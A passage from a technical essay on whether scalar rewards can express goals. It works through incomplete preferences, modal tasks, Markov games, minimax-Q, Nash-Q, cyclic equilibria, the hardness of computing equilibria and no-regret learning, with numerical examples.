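All of these rules assume completeness, meaning that the designer can rank any two policies. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues question this assumption, noting that a walk on the beach and breakfast may have no common measure of value. They quote Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as mass or length. Completeness fails if two experiences are comparable only in some respect and nothing settles which respect matters.

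A designer can allow for this by keeping a range of weights instead of one. Suppose the designer of the can-collecting robot thinks a rescue counts as a loss of three to five cans but cannot be more precise. A day with 20 cans and one rescue then cannot be ranked against a day with 16 cans and no rescue. A day with 22 cans and one rescue is worth at least 17 cans, so it is definitely better than the 16-can day. The robot can discard every policy that is worse than another policy at every weight in the range, but it cannot choose among the rest. Some multi-objective methods compute this remaining set and leave the choice to a person.

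A designer can also use a scalar reward anyway and accept the comparisons it adds. Abel and colleagues (2021) let a designer rank only some of the policies, and they count a reward as expressing the task if it agrees with the comparisons the designer did make. By that standard, gaps in a ranking never rule out a reward and may make one easier to find. By Bowling and colleagues' standard, the reward must reproduce the designer's preferences exactly, so it cannot add comparisons the designer did not make. Abel and colleagues' looser standard is enough for building a useful machine.

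### What the agent could have done

Skalse and Abate add a little-studied class of goals, which they call modal tasks. Their example is the instruction always to be *able* to return to the starting point, whether or not the agent does return. A robot that walks through a doorway disobeys this instruction in a building where the door locks behind it, but the same steps are fine in a building where the door stays open.

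Some tasks depend on what is possible, such as avoiding states from which there is no way back. Skalse and Abate proved that an ordinary reward can express such a task in any one environment. In this example, the designer can list those states and penalise entering them. But if a task really depends on what is possible, no single reward works in every environment. Writing the list requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and much of the appeal of reinforcement learning is that the designer doesn't need it.

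Modal tasks violate none of the five axioms, but they fall outside Bowling and colleagues' definition of a goal, which covers preferences about what happens, not about what could have happened. They may still be worth pursuing. For example, Skalse and Abate suggest that a robot trained in an imperfect simulation would be safer if it avoided both dangerous states and states from which it could quickly reach them.

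### Scalars, sums and states

We can sort these failures by whether a reward that depends on the agent's entire history could express the goal. Such a reward can express the task with the two lamps, the sub-tasks in a fixed order, the square root of the total return and the worse score in a single run. In those cases the state contained too little information, and fixing the problem requires a larger state.

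A scalar reward cannot express constraints on averages, variance penalties or the worse of two expected scores, even when it can depend on the whole history. A mean minus four times a variance, for example, is a scalar and ranks all policies. But it depends on how outcomes are spread across histories, so no assignment of rewards to individual histories has it as its expected value. These goals conflict with the hypothesis's requirement that the objective be the expected value of a sum, rather than with its use of a single number.

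Only strict priorities and incomparable values show a limit of the scalar itself. Strict priorities need a list of numbers, compared in order. Incomparable values need a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked, which a single number for each option cannot provide because any two numbers can be compared. People who hold either kind of value have a valid objection to the reward hypothesis.

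Some researchers would give up rewards for practical reasons, regardless of what rewards can express. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues that combining everything into one reward makes an agent's plans hard to interpret and reuse. It proposes planning directly with goals, constraints and a model of the world. It also points out that nobody knows how to break the value function for a game as large as Zelda into reusable parts when rewards are rare. This is an objection to the words "well thought of" in the reward hypothesis, because a goal may have an exact scalar reward and still be easier to plan for in another form.

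## A separate reward for each agent: why maximisation no longer defines a solution

When a single agent's goal satisfies the five axioms, a scalar reward can express it, and in a finite MDP that reward determines which policies are best. With several agents, each can have a scalar reward that expresses its goal and still have no best policy, because its return also depends on what the others do.

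### Markov games

The standard model is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille's *Stochastic games* (2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Littman brought it to machine learning in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), arguing that an MDP can only treat other agents as a fixed part of the environment.

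| | MDP | Markov game |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts at each step | One agent | All agents simultaneously |
| What moves the state | The agent's action | The combination of all actions |
| Reward at each step | One number | One number for each agent |
| Expected return depends on | The agent's policy | Every agent's policy |

With only one state, a Markov game is a payoff table that the agents play again and again.

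Garrido-Merchán gives a small example with two agents and two states, X and Y. Play moves to the other state after each step, whatever the agents do. The discount factor is 0.9. The table shows the first agent's reward, and the second agent receives the same amount with the opposite sign.

| First agent's action | In X, second plays A | In X, second plays B | In Y, second plays A | In Y, second plays B |
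|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Suppose the second agent plays A a quarter of the time in both states. The first agent then faces an ordinary MDP, and its best policy is B in X and A in Y, with an expected return of 13.3 starting from X. If the second agent plays A three quarters of the time instead, the first agent's best policy is A in X and B in Y, with an expected return of 8.6. The rewards are the same in both cases, so "maximise your return" does not define a best policy for the first agent unless the second agent's policy is also specified. The first agent faces an MDP only while that policy stays fixed, and the policy changes if the second agent is learning too.

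### Zero-sum games and the minimax value

In a zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss, so it makes sense to prepare for the worst. Littman therefore judges each policy by its return against the opponent that lowers that return most. Suppose the first agent plays A 80% of the time in both states. Starting from X, it earns 6.71 on average against an opponent that plays A 25% of the time, but −1.26 against one that plays a best response. The first figure depends as much on the opponent's mistakes as on the agent's policy, so only the second measures the policy by itself.

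The best guarantee comes from solving the payoff table in each state. In Y, if the first agent plays A with probability *p*, it earns 2 − 2*p* on average when the second agent plays A and 4*p* − 1 when the second agent plays B. The lower of these two numbers is highest when they are equal, at *p* = 1/2, which guarantees 1. In X, the best mix is also half and half, and it guarantees 0. Because play always moves to the other state, the values satisfy

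V(X) = 0 + 0.9 V(Y)

V(Y) = 1 + 0.9 V(X)

so V(X) = 0.9/0.19 = 4.737 and V(Y) = 5.263.

The second agent can limit the first to these values by playing A half of the time in X and two thirds of the time in Y. Neither agent can then do better by changing only its own policy, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that, in any finite zero-sum table, the highest average return one agent can guarantee itself equals the lowest to which the other can limit it. All equilibria of a zero-sum game therefore have the same value, and "maximise your return in the worst case" has a definite answer.

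In general, the next state can depend on the actions, so the entries of each table must include the value of what follows. If *a* is the agent's action and *o* the opponent's, the equations are

Q(s, a, o) = r(s, a, o) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a, o) V(s′)

V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σ π(a) Q(s, a, o)

where π is a mix of actions and the last sum runs over the agent's actions. The only change from the Bellman optimality equation is that a minimax value replaces the maximum.

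The update is still a contraction, for the same reason as with one agent. If no entry in a table changes by more than a certain amount, neither does the best guarantee. Value iteration therefore converges to a single solution. Shapley's model used a chance of stopping instead of a discount factor. The lecture notes *Shapley’s Stochastic Games* explain that if the game ends with probability at least *s* after each step and no reward is larger than *M* in size, the expected total is at most *M*/*s*.

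In a zero-sum Markov game, the optimal Q-values are also enough to find a Nash equilibrium. *Can We Find Nash Equilibria at a Linear Rate in Markov Games?* (2023) states the standard result that two policies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when, in every state, they solve the matrix game whose payoffs are the optimal Q-values.

### Minimax-Q and a game of soccer

Littman turned the minimax update into a learning algorithm, minimax-Q, which doesn't need the transition probabilities. The agent keeps an estimate for each combination of state, own action and opponent's action. When it receives a reward *r* and arrives in s′, it updates

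Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, o) + α (r + γV(s′))

where α is a small step size. It then uses linear programming to find the mix of actions with the best guarantee in *s*, and sets V(s) to that guarantee. Garrido-Merchán credits the proof of convergence to later work by Csaba Szepesvári and Littman, published in 1999.

Littman tested the algorithm on a simplified soccer game played on a four-by-five grid. A player with the ball loses it by trying to move into the other player's square. A clever defender can block any deterministic attacker forever, so a good attacker has to randomise. Littman trained two policies with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, which keeps no record of the opponent's action. For each algorithm, one policy trained against random moves and the other against a second learner of the same kind, each for a million steps. Littman then held each policy fixed and trained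 a challenger to beat it.

| Algorithm and training opponent | Games won against random moves | Games won against a hand-written policy | Games won against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random moves | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, second learner | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, random moves | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Q-learning, second learner | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0.0% |

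The Q-learner that trained against another Q-learner did best against the hand-written policy, but Littman found that its defence was perfect against that opponent only by luck. It never scored against its challenger. The minimax-Q policies did far better against their challengers but did not break even, as optimal policies would have, so a million steps had not been enough for them to converge.

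### One payoff table, several update rules

Outside zero-sum games, preparing for the worst can be far too pessimistic, because the other agent may have no reason to cause harm. *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) illustrates different kinds of equilibrium with the game of chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. The first driver's reward comes first in each cell.

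| | Second swerves | Second drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **First swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **First drives on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose these numbers are the Q-values in one state of a Markov game. To update the values of the states that lead to it, a learning method must reduce the table to one number for each agent. The slides *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich, 2006) list four rules for doing this: friend, foe, Nash and correlated equilibrium.

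| Rule | What it assumes | First driver's value |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | The other agent helps me get my best cell | 7 |
| Foe (minimax) | The other agent does its worst | 2 |
| Nash | The first drives on and the second swerves | 7 |
| Nash | The first swerves and the second drives on | 2 |
| Nash | Each swerves with probability 2/3 | 4.67 |
| Correlated equilibrium | A device recommends actions | 5.25 |

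In a correlated equilibrium, a device picks a combination of actions at random and tells each agent only its own action, and no agent can expect to gain by disobeying if the others obey. In this example, the device tells both drivers to swerve half of the time, only the first driver a quarter of the time, and only the second driver a quarter of the time. If a driver is told to swerve, the other will also swerve with probability 2/3, so swerving and driving on both have an expected payoff of 4.67. If a driver is told to drive on, the other will swerve, so driving on gives 7 and swerving gives 6.

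The choice of rule affects behaviour in earlier states. Suppose that one step earlier the first driver could leave and receive a certain 4.5, and that the discount factor is 0.9. Entering the game is worth 6.3 under the friend rule and 4.73 under the correlated one, so the driver should enter. It is worth 4.2 under the mixed Nash equilibrium and 1.8 under minimax, so the driver should leave. Garrido-Merchán points out that the rewards alone do not determine which rule is right. If both drivers use the friend rule, each drives on because they expect 7, and both get 0.

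Nash-Q, an algorithm by Junling Hu and Michael Wellman, aims to learn what *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* (2020) calls the Nash Q-value, which is an agent's expected return if all agents take given actions now and follow a Nash equilibrium from the next step on. Each agent keeps estimates of every agent's Q-values. When it reaches a new state, it finds a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by its estimates for that state and uses the equilibrium's value in the update.

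All agents have to select the same equilibrium for this to work, but that is not enough, because the update is no longer a contraction. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 and mutual defection gives each agent 1. If defecting against a cooperator gives 2.9, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and a rule that picks the equilibrium with the highest total reward gives each agent a value of 3. If it gives 3.1, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and each agent's value falls to 1. A change of 0.2 in the reward changes the value by 2, so small errors in the estimates can grow instead of shrinking.

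The convergence proof for Nash-Q avoids this with a strong assumption. Either every table that comes up during learning must have a combination of actions that is best for everyone, or every table must have a saddle point, an equilibrium at which neither agent suffers if the other deviates. The agents must also always choose equilibria of that type. Garrido-Merchán notes that nobody can check this assumption in advance and that it effectively limits the convergence guarantee to cooperative and zero-sum games. Using correlated equilibria has not extended the guarantee much. In *Correlated Q-Learning*, Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005) found that their algorithm learned correlated equilibria on a standard set of test games, but proved convergence only for zero-sum games and games in which all agents have the same interests.

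### Two games with the same Q-values

Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005) proved in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* that even the correct Q-values of an equilibrium can lack information the agents need to play it.

Their game has two states. Only agent 1 has a choice in state 1, and only agent 2 has a choice in state 2. The agent choosing can keep the game in its current state or send it to the other. The discount factor is 3/4. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that for every game of this kind there is another with the same Q-values but different rewards and a different equilibrium. The table compares their game with one such game, with agent 1's number first in each pair.

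| State | Action | Rewards in their game | Rewards in the partner | Q-values in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 keeps | 1, 0 | 1, 0.25 | 4, 4 |
| 1 | Agent 1 sends | 0, 3 | 0.25, 3 | 4, 6 |
| 2 | Agent 2 keeps | 3, 1 | 3.25, 1 | 7, 4 |
| 2 | Agent 2 sends | 0, 0 | 0, 0.25 | 3, 4 |

Neither game has an equilibrium in which both agents follow fixed, deterministic rules. If agent 1 always sends, agent 2 does best to send too, because it collects 3 each time agent 1 sends. But if agent 2 always sends, agent 1 does better to keep and earn 1 at every step. If agent 1 always keeps, agent 2 should keep too. Agent 1 should then send to collect the large reward in state 2, which returns the agents to the first case.

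The agents therefore have to randomise, even though they never move simultaneously and nothing is hidden from either. In the original game, agent 1 must be indifferent between its two actions. Keeping for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4, so sending must also be worth 4. Sending earns no immediate reward, so state 2 must be worth 4/0.75 = 16/3 to agent 1. If agent 2 sends with probability *q*, state 2 is worth 7(1 − *q*) + 3*q* = 7 − 4*q* to agent 1. Setting this equal to 16/3 gives *q* = 5/12. The same calculation for agent 2 shows that agent 1 must send with probability 2/3.

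In the partner game, state 2 is worth 5 to agent 1, because sending earns 0.25 in this game and 0.25 + 0.75 × 5 = 4. The equation 7 − 4*q* = 5 gives *q* = 1/2, and agent 1 also sends with probability 1/2. Each game has only one stationary equilibrium, that is, one where the probabilities in each state never change over time. An algorithm that uses only the Q-values cannot distinguish the two games, so any policy it derives from them will be wrong in at least one. If agent 1 used the partner game's probability of 1/2 in the original game, agent 2's best response would be never to send.

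The Q-values don't determine which mix agent 1 should play, because both of its actions are worth 4. The right mix is the one that keeps agent 2 indifferent, and that depends on how much state 1 is worth to agent 2. A single agent learning alone doesn't have this problem, since it can choose either of two equally good actions. Zinkevich and colleagues suggest that an algorithm could avoid the problem by storing state values as well, though they knew of no algorithm that did. If agent 1 sends with probability *p*, state 1 is worth 4 + 2*p* to agent 2, so a value of 16/3 identifies the original game's mix and a value of 5 identifies the partner game's.

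They proposed accepting a different kind of solution instead, a cyclic equilibrium, in which the agents rotate through a fixed series of policies. The 2006 slides by Greenwald and colleagues work through an example. In state 1, agent 1 can quit, which ends the game with rewards of 1 and −2, or send the game to state 2 for nothing. In state 2, agent 2 can quit, with rewards of 2 and −1, or send the game back. With a discount factor of 2/3, this four-step cycle is an equilibrium:

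| Step in the cycle | Agent 1, if in state 1 | Agent 2, if in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quits | Sends |
| 2 | Sends | Sends |
| 3 | Sends | Quits |
| 4 | Quits | Quits |

At step 3, for example, agent 2 can quit and get −1. If it sends the game back, agent 1 will quit at step 4 and agent 2 will get −2 × 2/3 = −1.33, so quitting is better. The agents need a shared clock to know which step they are in, and the cycles can be very long. In this game, the cycle has eight steps at a discount factor of 0.9 and 693,149 at 0.999999.

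Zinkevich and colleagues found that value iteration usually reached a stationary equilibrium in randomly generated games. In turn-taking games, it failed in about one game in ten at worst, and almost half of those failures were in games with no deterministic stationary equilibrium. In larger games with simultaneous moves, all the update rules they tried failed on 26% of the games, while a search for cycles succeeded about 99% of the time.

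### How hard it is to compute an equilibrium

Arlington Fink and Masayuki Takahashi separately proved in 1964 that every finite discounted Markov game has at least one stationary Nash equilibrium. Knowing that an equilibrium exists is not enough to find one, however, and for general-sum games there is probably no fast method that always works.

The evidence comes from a class of problems called PPAD. Deng, Mguni and colleagues (2021) explain it in *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* with a problem called End of the Line. The problem has an enormous set of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. One known point has an arrow out but none in. The path that starts there must end somewhere, since it can never loop back. The task is to find an end of any path, other than that starting point. A computer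 can quickly look up the neighbours of any point, but the number of points doubles with every extra binary digit in their labels, so following the path could take longer than the age of the universe.

A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in the class PPAD, including End of the Line. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a single payoff table with two players is already PPAD-hard. Deng and colleagues proved that finding a stationary equilibrium of a Markov game is also in PPAD, so adding states does not put the problem in a harder class.

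Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022) proved in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* that stationary Nash equilibria are PPAD-hard to find even when agents take turns, so that only one chooses in each state. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) obtained a similar result in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* for a much weaker requirement, the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which an agent must decide whether to follow the device before hearing its recommendation. Linear programming finds such an equilibrium quickly for a single payoff table, but in a Markov game it is PPAD-hard to find even an approximate stationary one that holds from every state, with only two agents taking turns. If the equilibrium has to hold only on average over the starting states, their proof of hardness relies on an additional conjecture.

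These results depend on the policies being stationary. If policies may also depend on the number of steps so far, an algorithm can start at a distant final step and work backwards. In a turn-taking game, it only has to choose the best action at each step for the agent whose turn it is. Discounting makes rewards beyond the final step too small to matter much. Jin and colleagues show that this method finds non-stationary Nash equilibria of turn-taking games quickly, as long as the discount factor is not too close to 1. They also found a fast method for stationary equilibria when each agent receives rewards in only one state, which it controls, and those rewards all have the same sign.

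When agents move simultaneously, working backwards yields coarse correlated equilibria quickly, and agents can also learn them from experience. Daskalakis and colleagues gave an algorithm for which the experience needed grows only in proportion to the number of agents. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025) gives a method that converges faster in games of fixed length. After *T* rounds of learning, the most an agent could gain by ignoring the device shrinks in proportion to (log *T*)/*T*, where the best earlier bound was (log *T*)⁵/*T*. Ignoring constants, the new bound is about 0.00001 after a million rounds, compared with 0.5 for the old one. The method assumes that each agent can find out the average reward and next state for each of its actions, given the others' current policies.

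The hardness results concern the worst case, and in many games an equilibrium is easy to compute. But computing an equilibrium quickly does not determine which one the agents should play. Chicken has three Nash equilibria, and a repeated game can have vastly more when policies can respond to past behaviour.

### When each agent has several rewards

In all of these results, each agent has a scalar reward. If agents instead receive several rewards at once and combine them with a non-linear utility function, an equilibrium may not even exist.

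An agent can apply its utility function to each outcome and average the results, or average the rewards first and apply the function to that average. Ropke, Roijers and colleagues (2021), in *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs*, give an example in which both methods are reasonable. Two residents share a small gym. One is an amateur who goes occasionally and cares about each workout separately. The other is an athlete who wants a balance between fitness and strength over many workouts, and whose utility is the product of the two average scores. If the amateur always runs, running gives the athlete scores of 4 and 1, and lifting weights gives 1 and 4. Either activity alone gives the athlete a utility of 4, but alternating between them gives an average of 2.5 on each score and a utility of 6.25.

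If every agent applies its utility function to each outcome, the rewards reduce to an ordinary scalar payoff table, and Nash's theorem applies. Rădulescu and colleagues proved that when agents apply non-linear utilities to their averages, a Nash equilibrium need not exist. A game with two actions each is enough to show this. Both agents receive the same pair of rewards:

| | Second plays A | Second plays B |
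|---|---|---|
| **First plays A** | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| **First plays B** | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |

The first agent's utility is the sum of the squares of its two average rewards, so the agent does better when they are unequal. The second agent's utility is their product, so that agent does better when they are equal. If the agents play A with probabilities *p* and *q*, the averages are *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*. The second agent can always make them equal by choosing *q* = 1 − *p*. The first agent then does best by moving *p* to 0 or 1, as far as possible from the balanced point. If it always plays A, the second agent answers with B. The first agent then switches to B, the second answers with A, and the first goes back to A. No pair of policies is stable, even if the policies are random.

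If both agents applied their utilities to each outcome instead, playing A half of the time would be an equilibrium, with utilities of 3 and 0.5. When they apply them to the averages, the same policies give the first agent a utility of 2, which it can raise to 2.5 by playing the same action every time.

The proof of Nash's theorem requires that if two actions are equally good responses, every mix of them is equally good too. This is true in an ordinary game because agents maximise expected values. In the game above, when the second agent plays A half the time, "always A" and "always B" are both best responses for the first, but every mix of them is worse, which violates the independence axiom. Game theory therefore relies on scalar expected utility just as reinforcement learning does, and giving it up would remove the guarantee that games have equilibria.

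Ropke and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists, even with non-linear utilities, if every agent's utility is continuous and quasiconcave. Quasiconcave means that a mix of two results is never worse than the worse of the two. The athlete's utility is quasiconcave, but the sum of squares is not. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) shows that continuity is not enough to guarantee an equilibrium, even if each utility also strictly increases with every reward.

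An agent can also keep its rewards separate and accept a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which no agent can improve on all of its objectives at once by changing its policy. *Online Scalarization in Vector-Valued Games* (Asadollahi, Hawkins and Hale, 2026) builds on an earlier result that these weak equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of all the scalar games that fixed weights can produce. This guarantees that a weak equilibrium exists, but the condition may rule out very few policies. In the game above, the two rewards always add up to 2, so no agent can improve both, and every pair of policies is a weak equilibrium.

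Asadollahi and colleagues use the weights to influence which equilibrium a game reaches. One player has fixed true weights, which represent how much each objective matters to it, but it may learn with different weights if that leads the other players to respond in a way that helps it more. A slower learning process chooses the weights it learns with and scores each choice by its true weights. In a test game with two equilibria, play reached the one the player preferred about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 50% when the weights did not adapt. The advantage comes from the other players' reactions, whereas Sorg's worm-seeking bird gained from a different reward because of its own limitations. Asadollahi and colleagues do not expect the advantage to persist against an opponent that always chooses the most damaging response.

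## Treating other learners as part of the environment

Instead of defining success by equilibrium when several agents act, a designer can take one agent's point of view, treat every other agent as part of its environment, and ask only how much reward that agent can collect. Silver and colleagues defend the scalar reward premise this way in their discussion of social intelligence, which they define as the ability to understand other agents and interact effectively with them.

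### The argument from *Reward is enough*

Their argument has four steps:

1. An agent observes other agents and affects them through its actions, just as it does with anything else in its environment.
2. An agent that can anticipate and influence other agents can usually collect more reward.
3. So if an environment calls for social skill, an agent that maximises reward will develop it.
4. Maximising reward can even do better than playing an equilibrium, because it takes advantage of other agents' mistakes. It also has a unique optimal value, whereas a general-sum game can have several equilibria with different values.

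The first step relies on a broad definition of the environment, in which the next observation can depend on everything that has happened so far. This definition covers an opponent that adapts to the agent, just as it covers a jammed door that opens only after several tries. If the agent cannot tell in advance which policies it will meet, it needs behaviour that works against all of them. If the others learn, it may have to bluff, hide information or act randomly so that they cannot exploit it. On this view, none of these skills needs its own reward.

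According to the third step, the agent will acquire social skill, which is different from good conduct. Silver and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness and so learns, among other things, to encourage young children to make less mess. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) answers that the robot could also get rid of the utensils, the pets and the children. That is a good reason to choose rewards carefully, but it doesn't refute the third step, because a robot that outwits a family also has a kind of social skill.

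The fourth step is easy to check in matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players show heads half the time and earn 0 on average. If the second player shows heads 60% of the time, the equilibrium policy still earns the first player 0 on average, but always showing heads earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Maximising reward therefore beats equilibrium play here, as long as the second player keeps showing heads 60% of the time.

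### When the other agents stay fixed

If the other agents' policies never change and depend only on the current state, the first agent faces an ordinary MDP. Its transition probabilities and rewards are averages over what the others might do:

p̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(o | s) p(s′ | s, a, o)

r̄(s, a) = Σ π(o | s) r(s, a, o)

Here *o* is the combination of the other agents' actions, π(o | s) is its probability in state *s*, and the sums run over all combinations. Every result about single agents then applies, including the existence of an optimal policy.

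A fixed policy can also react to the past. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The agent facing it needs a state that records its own last move, because that move determines what the opponent does next. With the rewards used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for its victim) and a discount factor of 0.9, always cooperating against tit-for-tat gives a return of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Always defecting gives 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, and alternating between defection and cooperation gives 26.3. An agent that cares only about its own reward will therefore learn to cooperate with this opponent, as the argument predicts.

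### When both players learn

Suppose each player in matching pennies improves their policy by following the gradient, the direction in which their own expected reward rises fastest. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that the first and second player show heads, and let x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. The first player's expected reward is xy and the second's is −xy.

Raising *p* slightly changes the first player's reward at a rate of 2y, and raising *q* changes the second player's at a rate of −2x. If both take a step of size η along their gradients, *p* grows by 2ηy and *q* falls by 2ηx, so

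x ← x + 4ηy

y ← y − 4ηx

The squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

(x + 4ηy)² + (y − 4ηx)² = (1 + 16η²)(x² + y²)

because the cross terms cancel. The factor 1 + 16η² is above 1 for any step size, so the players spiral away from the equilibrium. The table follows them for η = 0.05, which makes the factor 1.04.

| Steps | First player's chance of heads | Second player's chance of heads | Distance from equilibrium |
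|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 24 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 32 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

Both players calculate correctly. Each step would have raised, or at least not lowered, the player's reward if the other player's policy had stayed the same. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) describes this as learning with a moving target. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to standard methods being retrospective. They improve a policy using past data, which reflect policies the opponents no longer follow.

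The spiral also shows that the optimal value, though unique at each step, depends on the opponent's policy as much as on the reward. After 8 steps, the first player could earn at most 0.23 against the second player's current policy, by always showing tails. After 24 steps, it could earn at most 0.32, by always showing heads.

If the environment includes the opponent's learning rule, an agent facing a given rule still has a unique optimal value over the whole run. But when both agents maximise, both reach their optimal values only at an equilibrium, and a game such as chicken has several equilibria.

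### What uncoupled learning can reach

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that a large class of learning rules, not just the gradient, cannot in general settle at a Nash equilibrium. Learning is uncoupled if the change in a player's policy may depend on everyone's current policies and the player's own rewards, but not on the other players' rewards. Independent reinforcement learners are normally uncoupled, since each receives only its own reward.

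"Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium" (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) studies uncoupled learning rules, in which a player's adjustments don't depend on the other players' reward functions. It proves that no uncoupled rule that is smooth, deterministic and based only on current policies converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have exactly one. The proof doesn't assume that players try to increase their rewards, so pursuing one's own reward more cleverly under such a rule doesn't avoid the result.

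One of their examples has three players with two actions each. The first player wants to choose differently from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first. At the only equilibrium, every player chooses each action with probability 0.5. If the third player's rewards change slightly, so that one way of differing gives a higher reward than the other, the first player must play its first action with probability 0.52, say, to keep the third indifferent between its two actions, while the other two players stay at 0.5.

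A rule that always converges must stop at this new equilibrium. But the first player's rewards are the same in both games, and an uncoupled rule cannot use the difference in the third player's rewards. So in the original game, too, the first player stays at 0.52 when the others are at 0.5, and nothing pulls it directly back to 0.5. The same argument applies to the other two players. Near an equilibrium, the system has three growth rates, and reliable convergence requires all three to be negative (or to have negative real parts, if complex). Their sum equals the sum of the three direct pulls, which is zero, so they cannot all be negative.

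In some families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, a player can learn enough about the others' rewards from its own. Hart and Mas-Colell note that some uncoupled rules converge in every two-player zero-sum game. The spiral in matching pennies is therefore a fault of the plain gradient rule, whereas every rule of the kind they studied fails in the three-player game.

Random experimentation and memory can also help players reach an equilibrium. In Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can converge almost surely to an equilibrium without randomised actions, if the game has one. Yongacoglu and colleagues studied players who keep their policy whenever it is a best response and may otherwise switch to any other. They proved that in any finite game, from any starting point, some sequence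 of such switches ends at a Nash equilibrium.

The path to equilibrium can be odd. Suppose both players of matching pennies always show heads. The first player, who wins when the coins match, is satisfied and cannot move. If the second switched to its best response, tails, the first would want to switch too, and they would keep switching forever. Suppose the second instead shows heads a quarter of the time. Now neither is playing a best response, so both may move, and they can jump together to the equilibrium, where each shows heads half the time. That jump lowers the second player's expected reward from 0.5 to 0. The proof by Yongacoglu and colleagues generally works by making more players dissatisfied until every remaining move is allowed. It shows that a path exists, but not how learners could find it quickly.

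Milionis and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, dropped the restriction on information. They proved that in some games no dynamics, in continuous or discrete time, converge to the Nash equilibria in the sense they require, which is that the resting behaviour matches the whole set of equilibria. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) points out that the proof uses degenerate games, and that a trivial rule can still reach a single equilibrium in every game by picking one in advance and going straight to it. The 2026 paper concludes that the computational hardness of finding an equilibrium is the more important obstacle.

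### No-regret learning

Learners can reliably reach something weaker than a Nash equilibrium. An agent's regret is the reward it would have earned by always playing the best single action against the same moves by the others, minus the reward it earned. Under a no-regret method, average regret per round shrinks towards zero or below, whatever the others do. If every agent in a repeated game with a fixed payoff table uses such a method, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which no agent would gain by committing to one action in advance.

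Two drivers who take turns swerving in the game of chicken illustrate this. In odd rounds the first drives on and the second swerves, and in even rounds they swap. Each averages 4.5. Against the same moves by the other driver, always swerving would have earned 4 and always driving on would have earned 3.5, so neither has any regret. Each driver swerves in half of the rounds. If they instead chose independently, each swerving with probability one half, they would not be in a Nash equilibrium, because each could earn more by always swerving.

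Garrido-Merchán warns that no-regret learning often gets credit for reaching correlated equilibria when it reaches only coarse correlated equilibria. Suppose two agents rotate together through actions A, B and C, and earn 1, 1 and 0.5 each when they match. An agent that answers C with A would earn 0.6, and all other mismatches earn 0. The agents average 0.83, while an agent that used A throughout would have earned 0.53, and less with B or C. Neither agent has regret in the ordinary sense, so the rotation is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because each agent would have earned more by replacing C with A whenever C came up.

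Methods that also remove this second type of regret do reach correlated equilibria, and these methods can be uncoupled. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half seriously, a conservation law under which coordination must enter through either the equilibrium concept or the learning process.

### Beating the latest opponent

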